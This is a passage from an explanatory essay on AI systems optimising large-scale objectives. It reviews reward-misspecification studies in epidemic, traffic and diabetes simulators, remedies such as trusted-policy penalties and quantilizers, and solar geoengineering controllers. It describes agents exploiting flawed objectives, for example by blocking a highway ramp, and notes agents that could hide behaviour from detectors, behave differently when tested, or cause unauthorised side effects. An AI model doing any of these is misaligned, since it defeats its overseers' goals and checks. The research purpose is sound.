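Infants did better when older children also took the drug, probably because the older children passed on fewer infections. The age limit therefore meant about 3.8 more infant deaths per 1,000 infants per year, and older children lost any benefit they would have had. The limit's advantage was less macrolide resistance in the gut, which Doan and colleagues found to be 1.13 times as high when all the children received the drug as when only infants did. These figures come closest to a shadow price for the limit. The estimates are uncertain, but it is hard to see the limit as worthwhile unless the extra resistance turns out to be very deadly.

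A separate trial in Mali, LAKANA, treated only infants and found no reduction in deaths. Juma and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of antimicrobial resistance in the LAKANA trial of azithromycin administration in Mali*, found no increase in macrolide resistance with two doses a year, but couldn't rule out a modest increase with four doses.

WHO's panel expected to revise its advice within two or three years. In April 2026 WHO announced that it was updating the guideline, with a meeting planned for that summer. By then Niger, Nigeria, Burkina Faso and Mali were already giving azithromycin to all children aged 1 to 59 months. An AI with the 2020 age limit built in as a permanent rule would have continued to give it only to infants, while reporting that resistance was well under control.

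The long-term effect on resistance is still uncertain. Tom Lietman, an investigator on both MORDOR and AVENIR, told CIDRAP that resistance might level off because children stop taking the drug when they turn five. A study of MORDOR communities is consistent with this. It found no significant difference in gut resistance between communities treated for five years and those treated for two or three, but it had no placebo group for the full five years. A follow-up trial, AVENIR II, is collecting samples from children who arrive at health posts with respiratory or stomach illnesses, which should help show whether resistant bacteria are making children ill.

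## Limiting how hard the optimiser pushes, and testing it first

Prices, limits and vetoes can all be wrong, and the designers may not find out for years. They can reduce the damage by limiting how hard the AI pursues its objective and by testing it before it acts. Much of the evidence on how well this works comes from one small simulation of an epidemic.

### An epidemic without politics

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used four simulators to study what happens when AI agents with a flawed objective become more capable. One simulator models the spread of COVID-19 through a population resembling that of Austin, Texas. Every day, an agent sees test results, but not the true number of infections, and then tightens, relaxes or keeps the current restrictions, which have five levels. The researchers wrote nine flawed objectives, trained agents on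 each, and then scored the agents on a second objective that the agents never saw, which the researchers call the true one. The largest neural networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

| Simulator | Flaw in the objective | Worse true result? | Sudden change as agents grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | no | no |
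| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | yes | yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | no | no |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | yes | yes |
| Video game | Too little weight on smooth movement | no | no |
| Video game | Added penalty for shooting | no | no |
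| Diabetes | Health risk instead of cost of treatment | yes | no |

The traffic simulator provides an example of a sudden change. The agent controls a few of the cars joining a highway, and its objective is average speed. Small networks merged their cars, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and left them there. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway could drive faster, but the people stuck on the ramp never got to work.

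In the epidemic simulation, the true objective combined health, the economy and political cost. When the objective given to the agents left out political cost, larger agents imposed restrictions earlier, before many people were visibly ill, and the true score dropped sharply. The other flawed objective included all three but gave health too little weight, and it didn't cause a similar drop. This fits the theorems on omitted attributes, in which the damage comes from giving something no weight. But too little weight can also cause harm, as it did when the penalty for changing lanes was too small.

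Pan and colleagues also varied capabilities other than network size. When they randomly tested more of the simulated population, the epidemic agent had better information, but its true score fell slightly. In the video game, larger networks had caused no problem, but when agents were rewarded too little for smooth movement, their true scores rose at first and then fell as training continued.

Comparing the flawed and true objectives beforehand would have given little warning, because their scores were clearly positively correlated in most of the cases they examined, even in the behaviour of fully trained agents. The sudden changes are also a problem for anyone who tests a small version of an AI and assumes a larger one will behave similarly.

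### Is the "true" objective right?

The larger epidemic agents did well on health and the economy, keeping both intensive care use and average restrictions low. They scored badly because the true objective also penalises strict rules when few people are visibly ill. Pan and colleagues include this penalty because such rules may cause public unrest. That is a real concern, because people who stop cooperating can make later restrictions useless. But many public health officials would consider early action the best part of the agents' policy.

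Whether the early restrictions count as a success therefore depends on how much political cost matters. According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026), the true objective gives political cost and infections a weight of 10 each, and the level of restrictions a weight of 0.1. These quantities have different units, so the weights alone don't show which matters most. But somebody chose the weights, and a different choice could have made the early restrictions look like a success.

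The problem is plainer in the diabetes simulator, where an agent gives insulin to a simulated patient. Pan and colleagues assumed a patient with little money, so they treated cost as the true objective and health risk as the flawed one. The larger agent prevented more episodes of dangerously low blood sugar but used so much insulin that treatment cost more overall, even after counting the emergency visits it avoided. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) used the same simulator with the roles reversed, treating health as the true objective and saving money as the flawed one.

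*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses two "true" objectives for each simulator. One of the epidemic objectives favours strict, steady restrictions even when infection rates are low. One of the traffic objectives is average speed, the measure that had led Pan and colleagues' larger agents to block the ramp.

In all these experiments, "true" means an objective that the researchers wrote down and kept from the agent. The results are good evidence that a capable agent will neglect whatever its own objective leaves out, but much weaker evidence of whether people would dislike the outcome. The designers of a planetary AI won't have a hidden objective to check against, so if it scores low in such a test, they should question the score as well as the AI.

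### Staying near a trusted policy

One remedy is to penalise the AI for departing from a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) that people already trust. Laidlaw and colleagues subtract this penalty from the flawed objective that the agent pursues. Unlike an impact penalty, which compares states of the world with a baseline, this one compares the AI's behaviour with that of a trusted decision-maker.

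They argue that designers choose a proxy because it matches their real aim in ordinary circumstances. Average speed is a good sign of short commutes as long as people drive normally. Let r be the correlation between the flawed and true objectives under the trusted policy. Let G be the agent's gain on the flawed objective, in standard deviations, and let D measure how much the situations it reaches and the actions it takes there differ from those of the trusted policy. The gain on the true objective is then at least

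(1/r) × (G − √((1 − r²) × D)).

Suppose the agent restricts itself to half of the trusted policy's behaviour, measured by frequency, and keeps the relative proportions within that half. D is then 1. With a correlation of 0.8, the agent must gain more than 0.6 standard deviations on the flawed objective before the formula guarantees any real improvement. If it restricts itself to 1% of the trusted policy's behaviour, D is 99 and it must gain about 6 standard deviations. If it does something the trusted policy never does, the formula does not guarantee any improvement.

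A penalty that compares only actions, and not the situations they lead to, can miss large departures from the trusted policy. If a diabetes agent gives slightly less insulin than the trusted policy at each dose, its actions barely differ, but after enough doses the patient's blood sugar is far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that no penalty of the usual kind on actions alone can guarantee an improvement. Current chatbot training uses such a penalty. It works because a chatbot in this kind of training gives one answer and stops, but it may not be enough for agents that act over a long period.

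For the epidemic, the trusted policy imitated a mixture of hand-written rules and strategies that governments used during the pandemic. The table shows median true scores over five runs, and higher scores are better.

| Agent | True score |
|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −12.26 |
| Flawed objective, no penalty | −29.57 |
| Flawed objective, best penalty on actions | −12.20 |
| Flawed objective, best penalty on situations | −10.24 |
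| Trained on the true objective | −2.65 |

In the epidemic simulator, the best penalty prevented the disaster, and the agent achieved about 21% of the improvement over the trusted policy that training on the true objective made possible. The figures were about 84% in the traffic simulator and 86% in the diabetes simulator. The epidemic figure was probably lower because the best policy was too different from anything governments had tried.

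These scores are also somewhat inflated, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried many penalty strengths and reported the one with the best true score. A real designer couldn't choose the strength that way. With one distance measure, doubling the strength changed the median score from −58.08, far worse than with no penalty, to −10.60. With another, the choice of strength mattered less, and all but the weakest of seven strengths beat the trusted policy.

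### Choosing at random from good ordinary plans

In *Quantilizers*, Taylor (2016) proposed a simpler restraint. A quantilizer is an AI that ranks ordinary plans by its objective and picks one at random from the top few percent, instead of searching for the best possible plan.

Suppose experts could draw up 10,000 ordinary plans, all equally likely, and one of them would lead to a catastrophe that nobody has foreseen. If that plan scores highest, an AI that always takes the top plan will choose it. An AI that instead picks at random from the best 1%, or 100 plans, has at most a 1 in 100 chance of choosing it. That is no more than 100 times the risk of picking at random from all 10,000. In general, picking from the top fraction q multiplies the risk by at most 1/q.

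This bound applies to any harm, including harms that nobody listed or that the objective describes badly. But it is only useful if the harm is rare among ordinary plans. If one ordinary plan in 50 would empty an aquifer, a limit of 100 times that risk gives no protection. Repeated choices also weaken the bound. An AI that chooses the first half of a programme from the best 1% of plans, then the second half in the same way, could multiply a risk by 10,000.

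The designers also have to decide what counts as ordinary. If they use past proposals for meeting climate targets, many will include enormous plantations of energy crops. A plan picked at random from them would count as ordinary and still take a great deal of land.

### Aiming for a range

Another way to reduce the pressure is to give the AI a target range instead of asking for as much as possible. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that aim for target ranges on several quantities at once. People might ask for a cut of 9 to 11 Gt a year that takes between 0 and 100 million hectares. The agent works out which totals it could still reach from each situation, then chooses actions that keep the target within reach. Many actions usually qualify, so it can prefer cautious ones.

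An agent like this has no reason to convert another million hectares to save the last few dollars. But the target applies to the average total across possible outcomes. If one plan cuts 6 Gt and another cuts 14 Gt, the agent can toss a coin between them and meet a target of 10 Gt on average, although neither outcome is in the target range. The designers would need further rules to prevent such gambles.

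The ranges also cover only the quantities that somebody named. Russell's machine could bring the oceans' pH to exactly the requested level and still use up a quarter of the oxygen. A target range removes the incentive to go to extremes on the stated objective, but unlike a quantilizer, it doesn't make the agent prefer familiar methods. An AI could combine the two by choosing at random among ordinary plans that fall within the range.

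### Repairing the objective

All these methods leave the flawed objective as it is. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) proposes a method for correcting it. The researchers train an agent on the current objective and run it alongside a trusted policy. A judge compares pairs of simulated epidemics, one from each, and picks the one that turned out better. The researchers train a neural network on these choices to learn a correction, add it to the objective, and repeat the cycle.

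When the judge and the objective disagree about which of two epidemics is better, the correction could raise the score of the one the judge prefers or lower the score of the other. The method initially favours lowering, because flawed objectives often reward bad behaviour too highly. It also avoids changing scores where the objective and the judge already agree.

In all four simulators, the repaired objective produced agents that beat the trusted policy. In the epidemic simulator, after two rounds, they did substantially better than agents trained by any of the alternatives, including the penalty for leaving the trusted policy. A randomly initialised policy worked almost as well as the trusted one, because the method uses it only as a contrast.

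In the epidemic experiment, however, a formula supplied the answers instead of people, using the true objective and adding some random errors. Every round used 6,241 comparisons, each between two courses of events lasting 192 days. A person who took one minute over each comparison would need about 104 hours per round. People might also find the comparisons hard or disagree about the answers. When the researchers doubled the noise in the answers in the simplest simulator, the result got worse. The experiment shows that the method can recover an objective that somebody already has in exact form, but a planetary AI would need it to work when people have only a rough idea of what they want.

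A language model could do some of the judging. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) first had Google's Gemini 3 write objectives directly from descriptions of what people wanted. They scored how closely the written and true objectives agreed in ranking 500 simulated runs, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Even with an extremely detailed description of the first true objective, Gemini's version scored no higher than 0.21 in any of the three simulators.

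It did better when it answered a series of questions about imagined outcomes, such as whether a few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown would be better than more cases under looser rules. With the same detailed description, agreement rose to 0.84 for diabetes but only 0.32 for the epidemic. The method needs no real epidemics or risky trials, which is an advantage for a planetary task, but an agreement of 0.32 is too low to hand the result to a powerful optimiser.

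### Planning for the worst plausible objective

Designers can treat the true objective as unknown instead of trying to repair the flawed one. Liu and colleagues consider every objective that has a given correlation with the flawed one under the trusted policy. They train the agent to do as well as possible under whichever of these objectives would give it the lowest score.

Suppose plan A would score 10 if the proxy is right and −20 if the proxy leaves out something people care a lot about, while plan B would score 4 in the first case and 2 in the second. The agent chooses B, even if A is more likely to be the better plan. In the experiments, agents trained this way had better worst-case scores than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty, and their true scores remained competitive.

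The designers have to guess the correlation, because nobody can measure agreement with an unknown objective. For the epidemic, Liu and colleagues used 0.7, which gave the best worst-case score of the values they tried. They also acknowledge that planning for the worst can make an agent too cautious, especially if it has to guard against objectives that no person would hold.

A second version therefore considers only objectives built from a list of known features, such as infections, the level of restrictions and how often the rules change. This gives the agent fewer strange objectives to guard against, and the designers can see which weights would do the most harm. But when the researchers scored the agents on objectives that included political cost, which was not on the list, the second version lost some of its advantage, while the general version was barely affected. A planner that guards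 only against wrong weights on listed features can still do harm through features the list omits.

### When no ordinary plan is good enough

Planetary targets often require something nobody has done before. For example, no government has ever run a programme that removes billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year and stores it underground. All these restraints rely on familiar behaviour or human judgement to determine what is safe, so when every familiar plan falls short, they hinder progress towards the target or become unreliable.

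An AI that stays near a trusted policy will miss the target. That may be acceptable if it still improves on what people would have done, and the designers can at least see how far it fell short. Weakening the penalty would let it move further from that policy, but judging by the epidemic scores, the result could get much worse before the designers noticed.

A quantilizer has a sharper version of this problem. Suppose one ordinary plan in a million would meet the target. A quantilizer that picks from the best 1% has a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing such a plan. To be sure of choosing one, it would have to pick from the best millionth. Doing so could multiply other risks by a million, so a catastrophe that was a 1 in 10,000 chance among ordinary plans could become certain.

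An agent that aims for a range is guaranteed to reach it only if the range is achievable. If it isn't, people have to lower the target or give the agent new methods. Planning for the worst tends to rule out unfamiliar methods, because the agreement between the objectives covers only situations that the trusted policy enters. In other situations, the outcome could be arbitrarily bad by the true objective, so the agent would avoid even a harmless new technology.

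Repairing the objective restricts the agent least, since the final agent may do things the trusted policy never did. But it relies on people's ability to judge outcomes that nobody has experienced. For example, they would have to compare two simulated centuries of climate policy and notice what was wrong with the one that looked better.

The designers can also make more plans ordinary by trying new methods on a small scale and gradually adding the successful ones. This is slow and won't reveal harms that appear only at full scale, but it gives people some experience with a method before the AI relies on it.

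### Agents inside climate models

A few researchers have trained agents in models of the climate and the economy that are far simpler than the integrated assessment models behind IPCC reports. In *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies* (2019), Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues looked for policies that stay within both environmental and economic limits. Their agent learned that success depended on when it combined carbon taxes with subsidies for renewable energy. Because the objective included an economic limit, the agent couldn't succeed by shutting down the economy.

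*Crafting desirable climate trajectories with RL explored socio-environmental simulations* (Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) puts several agents into such a model to represent different countries or interests. Cooperating agents consistently found paths with lower emissions and a stronger economy. When agents competed, for example because they had opposing rewards, they rarely reached a desirable future.

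A country could therefore write an excellent objective for its own planetary AI and still get a poor result if other countries' AIs worked against it. A test with one agent would miss this. These models are too simple to predict how real countries would behave, and they are even less useful for finding side effects. A model that contains only a few totals, such as carbon, output and renewable energy, cannot show harm to a village or wetland.

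### Catching the change before release

Since a larger agent can behave very differently from a smaller one, the designers need to test the system they intend to use. Pan and colleagues tried to detect harmful agents without access to the true objective. Their detectors compared an agent's choices with those a trusted policy would have made in the same situations, and flagged the agent if they differed too much.

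Each detector's score is the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen bad agent as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 50%. In the epidemic, the three detectors scored 45%, 60% and 88%. The best one scored only 57% in one of the traffic cases. Each detector did poorly on at least one task, and the designers of a new system wouldn't know beforehand which to trust. The sample was also small, with 13 epidemic agents, six of them bad.

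Such a detector flags unusual behaviour, so it would flag a much better epidemic policy for the same reason as a much worse one. It also becomes less reliable if developers train the AI to avoid setting it off, because the AI may learn to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it.

### Side effects in office work

Tests of current language-model agents mostly use ordinary computer work. For example, a tester can ask an agent to tidy a shared folder, then check whether it met the goal and whether it changed anything without permission.

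The second check matters even when the agent succeeds. If one in ten runs that met the goal also caused an unauthorised side effect, a grader that checked only the goal would still pass those runs.

At that rate, if the agent completed 20 tasks, each with the same independent risk, the chance of at least one unauthorised side effect would be about 88%. A planetary programme would involve many thousands of tasks. Most of the side effects might be trivial, so designers need to know how serious they are as well as how many there are.

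Office tasks are useful tests because the rules are fairly clear. If an agent deletes a file it had no permission to touch, a tester can notice within minutes and restore it. An AI that oversteps in such a simple setting shouldn't be in charge of anything larger.

Passing an office test is much weaker evidence. In an office, somebody has usually decided what the agent may change, but no such list exists for the planet. An agent could respect every permission it received and still raise the price of wheat by buying land, because no single purchase was forbidden. The harm might take decades to appear, and it might come from thousands of acceptable actions together. An office agent also has few powerful options, so the test can't show what it would do with a catalyst that could change the atmosphere. A capable model may also recognise the test and behave more carefully than usual.

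A closer test would copy Pan and colleagues' method. Testers could put a language-model agent into a detailed simulation of an epidemic or of the world's land, leave something important out of its objective, and score that thing separately. For example, they could score Shi and colleagues' agents, which rescheduled travel between US states, on missed funerals and lost jobs without telling the agents. Testers should repeat the test with each new model, since an earlier model's good behaviour might not carry over. The test can show whether an agent protects things its objective leaves out, but only if the testers thought to include those things in the simulation.

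## Effects that last or must be kept up: solar geoengineering

Even thorough testing can miss a side effect that appears years into a programme. People would normally stop the programme, but stopping can itself be dangerous. Solar geoengineering is the best-studied example.

In the most discussed version, aircraft release sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up, in the stratosphere, where it forms a thin haze of droplets that reflect sunlight. Volcanoes occasionally do the same. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the world by up to about 0.5°C, according to *Can geoengineering be optimised?* (Hornigold, 2023). The droplets fall out over a year or two, so the aircraft have to keep flying for as long as people want the cooling.

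### A temperature target without emissions cuts

The Earth warms when it absorbs more energy from the sun than it sends back to space. Greenhouse gases cause warming by reducing the energy going out. A reflective haze can offset this warming by blocking some of the incoming sunlight, so an AI told to keep warming below 1.5°C could succeed by creating one while emissions continued to rise.

Solar geoengineering would also cost far less than cutting emissions. Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, assume that a very large programme costs $50 billion to set up and $12.5 billion a year to run, which matches the highest estimates they found. The example planner spends $560 billion a year to cut 10 Gt of carbon dioxide. Since 1,000 Gt causes about 0.45°C of warming, the planner would need 22 years and about $12 trillion to prevent 0.1°C. The same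 money would run the geoengineering programme for nearly a thousand years. If its objective were to limit warming at the lowest cost, the planner would hardly cut emissions.

The haze would not stop the oceans from absorbing carbon dioxide and becoming more acidic. With very high emissions, the pH of surface water would fall by about 0.3 this century, roughly doubling the concentration of hydrogen ions. The planner would control the temperature but neglect acidification, the problem that Russell's machine was supposed to solve. The haze would also change rainfall and make people dependent on continued cooling.

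### How a controller holds the temperature

Climate researchers have built a simple automatic planner of this kind and run it inside climate models. Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues describe it in *First Simulations of Designing Stratospheric Sulfate Aerosol Geoengineering to Meet Multiple Simultaneous Climate Objectives* (2017), which used a scenario with very high emissions from 2020 to 2099. The planner had to keep three quantities at their 2020 levels: the average global temperature, the temperature difference between the hemispheres, and the temperature difference between the equator and the poles. It could inject sulphur dioxide at four latitudes, 15 and 30 degrees north and south.

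The controller repeats the same steps every simulated year:

1. It starts with a forecast of how much haze the year will need. The model warms by about 0.06°C a year, and one unit of optical depth, a measure of how much light the haze blocks, cools it by about 5.3°C. The forecast therefore adds 0.011 units a year.
2. The climate model runs for a year, and the controller compares the three temperature measures with their targets.
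3. It calculates a correction for each target. For the global average, this is 0.028 times the latest error plus 0.028 times the sum of all errors so far.
4. It converts the corrected haze pattern into an amount of sulphur dioxide for each latitude, and the next year begins.

Suppose the world is 0.2°C too warm in the first year. The correction is 0.028 × 0.2 for that year's error plus 0.028 × 0.2 for the sum of errors so far, or 0.0112 units, which doubles the haze planned for that year. If the world is still 0.1°C too warm a year later, the correction is 0.028 × 0.1 + 0.028 × 0.3, which is again 0.0112 units. Because the second term includes past errors, the extra haze stays in place until the temperature reaches the target, and some of it remains afterwards, which helps keep the warming from returning.

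The controller met all three targets. The global average temperature typically stayed within about 0.2°C of its 2020 level, although emissions would otherwise have raised it by nearly 5°C in the model. In the last year the controller injected 51 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, and the haze was more than twice as thick as the haze from the Pinatubo eruption at its peak.

The controller also compensated for a mistake by its designers. They had predicted that it would need large injections in the southern hemisphere, because they had relied on ten-year simulations, which were too short for the Southern Ocean to cool much. The controller responded to the actual temperatures and injected far less there. But this kind of feedback works only for the quantities it measures. Kravitz and colleagues point out that the controller responds to a temperature error whatever its cause, so if emissions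 rose faster than expected, it would add more sulphur.

### What each extra target changes

Kravitz and colleagues added the second and third targets because of side effects in earlier simulations. Injecting sulphur near the equator tends to cool the northern hemisphere more than the southern, which can shift the tropical rain belt. It also overcools the tropics and leaves the poles too warm. With three targets, the controller injected most of the sulphur at 30 degrees north and south.

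Some side effects remained. The targets were annual averages, but the haze can cool the polar regions only when the sun is up. Greenhouse gases warm them all year, especially in winter. The controller met the annual targets by making polar summers too cold and leaving winters too warm. Arctic sea ice in September grew beyond its 2020 extent. There was only one simulation, and none of the regional differences in temperature or rainfall was statistically significant.

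Lee, Visioni and colleagues (2026), in *G6-1.5K-SAI and G6sulfur*, tested a simpler design in four climate models. Emissions were moderate, and cooling began in 2035. Each controller targeted only the global average temperature and split the sulphur evenly between 30 degrees north and 30 degrees south. The table shows averages for 2065 to 2084.

| Model | Cooling | Sulphur dioxide, million tonnes a year | Compared with 2020–2039 |
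|---|---|---|---|
| CESM (US) | 1.3°C | 11.7 | north mostly too cool, south mostly too warm |
| E3SM (US) | 1.5°C | 15.0 | smallest differences |
| MIROC (Japan) | 1.1°C | 8.9 | most of the tropics and mid-latitudes too cool, polar warming remains |
| UKESM (UK) | 1.9°C | 14.5 | most of the tropics and mid-latitudes too cool, polar warming remains |

All four controllers roughly held the global average, so they would have seemed equally successful if judged on that alone. Extra targets can help a lot in one model and very little in another. In an earlier experiment with all three targets, the controller in CESM restored temperatures nearly everywhere by putting about 60% of the sulphur at 15 degrees south. In UKESM, the pattern of errors was much the same with three targets as with one.

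The models' estimates of cooling were close, at about 0.11°C for each million tonnes a year. Lee and colleagues warn that this agreement may not mean the estimates are right, because the models represent the haze in similar ways and their results differ at the intermediate steps.

### Temperature or rainfall

No setting of the controller can restore both average temperature and average rainfall. Sunlight drives evaporation, so blocking it reduces rainfall more per degree than greenhouse warming increases it. Suppose greenhouse gases add 2% to global rainfall for each degree of warming, and the haze removes 3% for each degree of cooling. If the gases cause 3°C of warming, cancelling all of it leaves rainfall 3% below its original level. Restoring the rainfall takes only 2°C of cooling, but leaves the world 1°C too warm. These numbers are invented, but rainfall also drops in the simulations.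 In Kravitz and colleagues' run, global rainfall fell below its 2020 level.

An earlier study by Lee's group, *Expanding the design space of stratospheric aerosol geoengineering to include precipitation-based objectives* (2020), tried both choices. One controller managed global temperature, the position of the tropical rain belt and Arctic sea ice. The other managed global rainfall instead of temperature. Both kept the rain belt close to its target, but the temperature controller ended with too much sea ice and the rainfall controller with too little.

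Global averages also don't show how particular farmers are affected. In Lee and colleagues' four models, rainfall changed most near the equator. The haze reversed some of the changes caused by warming, worsened others and introduced new ones, but the locations differed between models. Kravitz and colleagues advise anyone who cares about the rain belt to control its position directly rather than rely on the temperature difference between the hemispheres, which is an imperfect proxy for it.

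### What happens when the cooling stops

If people suddenly stopped a large programme, the greenhouse gases would remain, and the warming that the haze had masked would arrive very quickly. Researchers call this termination shock. Parker and Irvine summarise simulations of a sudden change in the energy balance, in which about a quarter of the eventual warming occurs within a year and half within a decade.

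By that rule, stopping Kravitz and colleagues' programme in 2099 would warm the world by about 2.4°C in ten years. The rate of warming peaks at about 0.2°C a decade in scenarios with deep emissions cuts, and at about 0.5°C a decade in those with very high emissions. Matthews and Caldeira (2007) found that a failed programme could cause warming up to 20 times as fast as the rate at the time of their study. Plants, animals and farmers would have far less time to adjust than under ordinary climate change.

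Parker and Irvine argue that such a shock is much easier to avoid than most commentators assume. It would happen only if a programme that was masking a lot of warming stopped suddenly and did not resume for a long time. If the haze were masking less than about 0.4°C, even an immediate stop would add no more than about 0.2°C in the first decade. A larger programme could end safely if people phased it out slowly. At 0.2°C a decade, the phase-out would take 50 years for each degree of masked warming, or about 240 years for the programme in Kravitz and colleagues' simulation.

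There would also be time to repair the system if the flights stopped. About 92% of the haze would remain after a month, and the haze would take more than eight months to fall by half. The oceans would delay the warming further. Temperatures would hardly change if flights resumed within a few months. Parker and Irvine therefore recommend that several countries keep spare aircraft, so that a terrorist attack or a regional disaster couldn't end the cooling.

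They also estimate that, in a global economic collapse, world output would have to fall by more than 90% before restarting the programme cost the 20 largest economies over 1% of their remaining output. By comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's output by 21%. A nuclear war or an extreme pandemic could still stop the flights, and the rapid warming would then make it even harder for survivors to recover.

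A government that wanted to end the programme couldn't do so alone if other countries were able to continue it. That makes a shock less likely, but a region suffering from drought might be unable to stop the programme that caused it. Parker and Irvine acknowledge this drawback. They say that a robust system is possible, not that anyone would build one, and their argument depends on the technology being cheap enough for several countries to own. An AI could weaken their argument further, because if one AI ran every fleet, a single fault or cyberattack could ground them all, however many airfields they used.

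### When a chance of failure reverses the economic case

Early economic studies made solar geoengineering look like a bargain because they assumed it would never stop. Goes, Tuana and Keller (2011) added a chance of interruption to a modified version of the DICE model and compared two policies starting in 2015. The first cut emissions along the best available path. The second made no cuts and used haze to cancel all the extra heating, with some chance that the haze programme would end permanently after 50 years. Damage in the model depended on the speed of warming as well as the temperature.

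Bickel and Agrawal (2012), in *Reexamining the economics of aerosol geoengineering*, rebuilt this model and got similar results. The highest acceptable chance of interruption is

(C − E) / (C − I),

where C is the value of uninterrupted geoengineering, E the value of cutting emissions and I the value of interrupted geoengineering. If these were 100, 97 and 80, for example, the limit would be 3/20, or 15%. That happens to be close to the real result. When Bickel and Agrawal averaged over 6,300 combinations of assumptions about the climate and the economy, geoengineering failed the test whenever the chance of interruption exceeded about 15%, even if the haze itself did no harm.

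They then showed how much this depended on the comparison. Harm from the haze means the yearly loss of world output that the haze causes when it offsets the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

| Change to the comparison | When geoengineering passes |
|---|---|
| None | only if the chance of interruption is below 15%, and less if the haze does harm |
| People start cutting emissions after an interruption | if the chance is below 89% and the haze does no harm |
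| The same event would also end emissions cuts | at any chance, if harm is below 0.11% |
| Higher discount rate, as in the original DICE | at any chance, if harm is below 0.5% |
| A smaller amount of haze alongside emissions cuts | at any chance, if harm is below 0.7% |

The last comparison is closest to what most supporters of solar geoengineering propose, and it is a reasonable argument for studying a modest programme. But the original comparison is closer to what an AI with only a temperature target would do, because its objective would give it no reason to cut emissions as well. The higher discount rate is a weak defence, since it helps mainly by giving less weight to the people who would live through the interruption.

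In later economic models, the recommended policy often includes solar geoengineering but also tends to cut emissions more slowly. Clark (2025), in *Solar geoengineering, delay, and addiction*, quotes several examples, including one in which the technology "unambiguously results in higher emissions" as well as lower temperatures. This conflicts with the usual promise that geoengineering will only supplement emissions cuts. Clark compares the result to opioid addiction, because people today spend less on treating the cause, emissions, and later generations need a larger dose of geoengineering. *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* adds that governments would probably turn to geoengineering because they had failed to cut emissions, and that the same failure would make it harder for them to manage the programme and phase it out.

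### Deaths avoided

Refusing to cool the planet could also lead to many deaths. *Impact of solar geoengineering on temperature-attributable mortality* (Harding, Vecchi and colleagues, 2024) estimates that cooling the world by 1°C in 2080, when it would otherwise be 2.5°C warmer than before industrialisation, would reduce temperature-related deaths by about 400,000 a year. Deaths would fall most in hot, poor regions and rise in some cooler, richer ones.

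The central estimate is about 13 times the expected deaths from the haze's direct effects on air quality and the ozone layer, but the 90% range runs from 2.7 million fewer deaths a year to 1.2 million more. The study also doesn't count deaths from an interruption. If the central figure is right, 50 years of cooling would save about 20 million people, a strong reason not to dismiss the idea because of a small risk. But a planner can't use the figure to justify a large programme without estimating how many people a sudden stop would kill.

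### The ships that cooled the planet

In 2020 a rule meant to reduce deaths from ships' exhaust accidentally removed some of the cooling that the exhaust caused. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, lowered the limit on sulphur in ships' fuel from 3.5% to 0.5%, which it expected to cut sulphur emissions by about 8.5 million tonnes a year. Sulphur particles brighten the low clouds over shipping routes, making them reflect more sunlight, so the ocean absorbed more heat when ships switched to cleaner fuel.

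Estimates of the effect's size differ by about a factor of four, though nobody disputes its direction. Jordan and Henry (2024) used the UK's climate model and found average warming of about 0.05°C in the 2020s. Quaglia and Visioni (2024) found about 0.08°C with a US model. Yuan and colleagues (2024) estimated 0.16°C over about seven years and called the rule an "inadvertent geoengineering termination shock". Hansen and colleagues (2025) put it at about 0.2°C, which would explain much of the sudden warming in 2023.

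The dispute is partly about how strongly clouds respond to particles and partly about how quickly the warming appears. Yuan and colleagues used a very simple calculation that left out the slow flow of heat into the deep ocean, so their estimate probably has the warming appearing too quickly. Watson-Parris and colleagues (2025) compared several climate models and found that the effect on surface temperature was within the range of natural variation. The lower estimates therefore seem more likely, though temperature records alone aren't yet enough to settle the question.

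The rule was probably still a good one. Sofiev and colleagues (2018) predicted that it would reduce deaths from ships' air pollution by about a third, or roughly 130,000 a year. Harding and colleagues' central estimate, scaled down, implies that 0.05°C of warming would cause about 20,000 deaths a year, and 0.2°C about 80,000. This comparison is very crude, because it applies a result for 2080 to the present and ignores every other effect of warming. But it suggests that the rule prevents more deaths than the added warming causes, even if the highest warming estimate is correct.

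Sofiev and colleagues predicted the loss of cooling two years before the rule took effect, so regulators could have considered it in their decision. An AI told to reduce deaths from air pollution would also need to predict such losses, because cleaning up some pollution removes a useful side effect. It could then recommend faster cuts in methane, for example, to make up for the lost cooling. The effect of a small solar geoengineering trial might also be hard to measure, since several years of satellite data and modelling haven't settled how much a change of this size affects the temperature.

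### Duration, exit cost and the chance of interruption

A yearly total of costs and benefits doesn't show whether people can stop a plan tomorrow or have to continue it for centuries. For plans like these, the designers need three more figures.

The first is duration, which should include the time needed for whatever has to happen before the programme can end. Before solar geoengineering can end, people have to remove the carbon dioxide or accept the warming. At a net removal rate of 11 Gt a year, a programme that masked 1°C would last about 200 years after emissions reached net zero. Hornigold examines shorter programmes that only reduce the peak of an overshoot, and finds that avoiding more warming requires a longer commitment.

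Stopping in the least harmful way would do almost no harm while the haze masks only a few tenths of a degree of warming, but the harm increases with each year that the AI adds sulphur instead of cutting emissions. The designers could make the AI report every year how much harm stopping would do, and forbid it to mask more than 0.4°C without new approval. Up to that limit, people could still stop quickly if they discovered a serious side effect.

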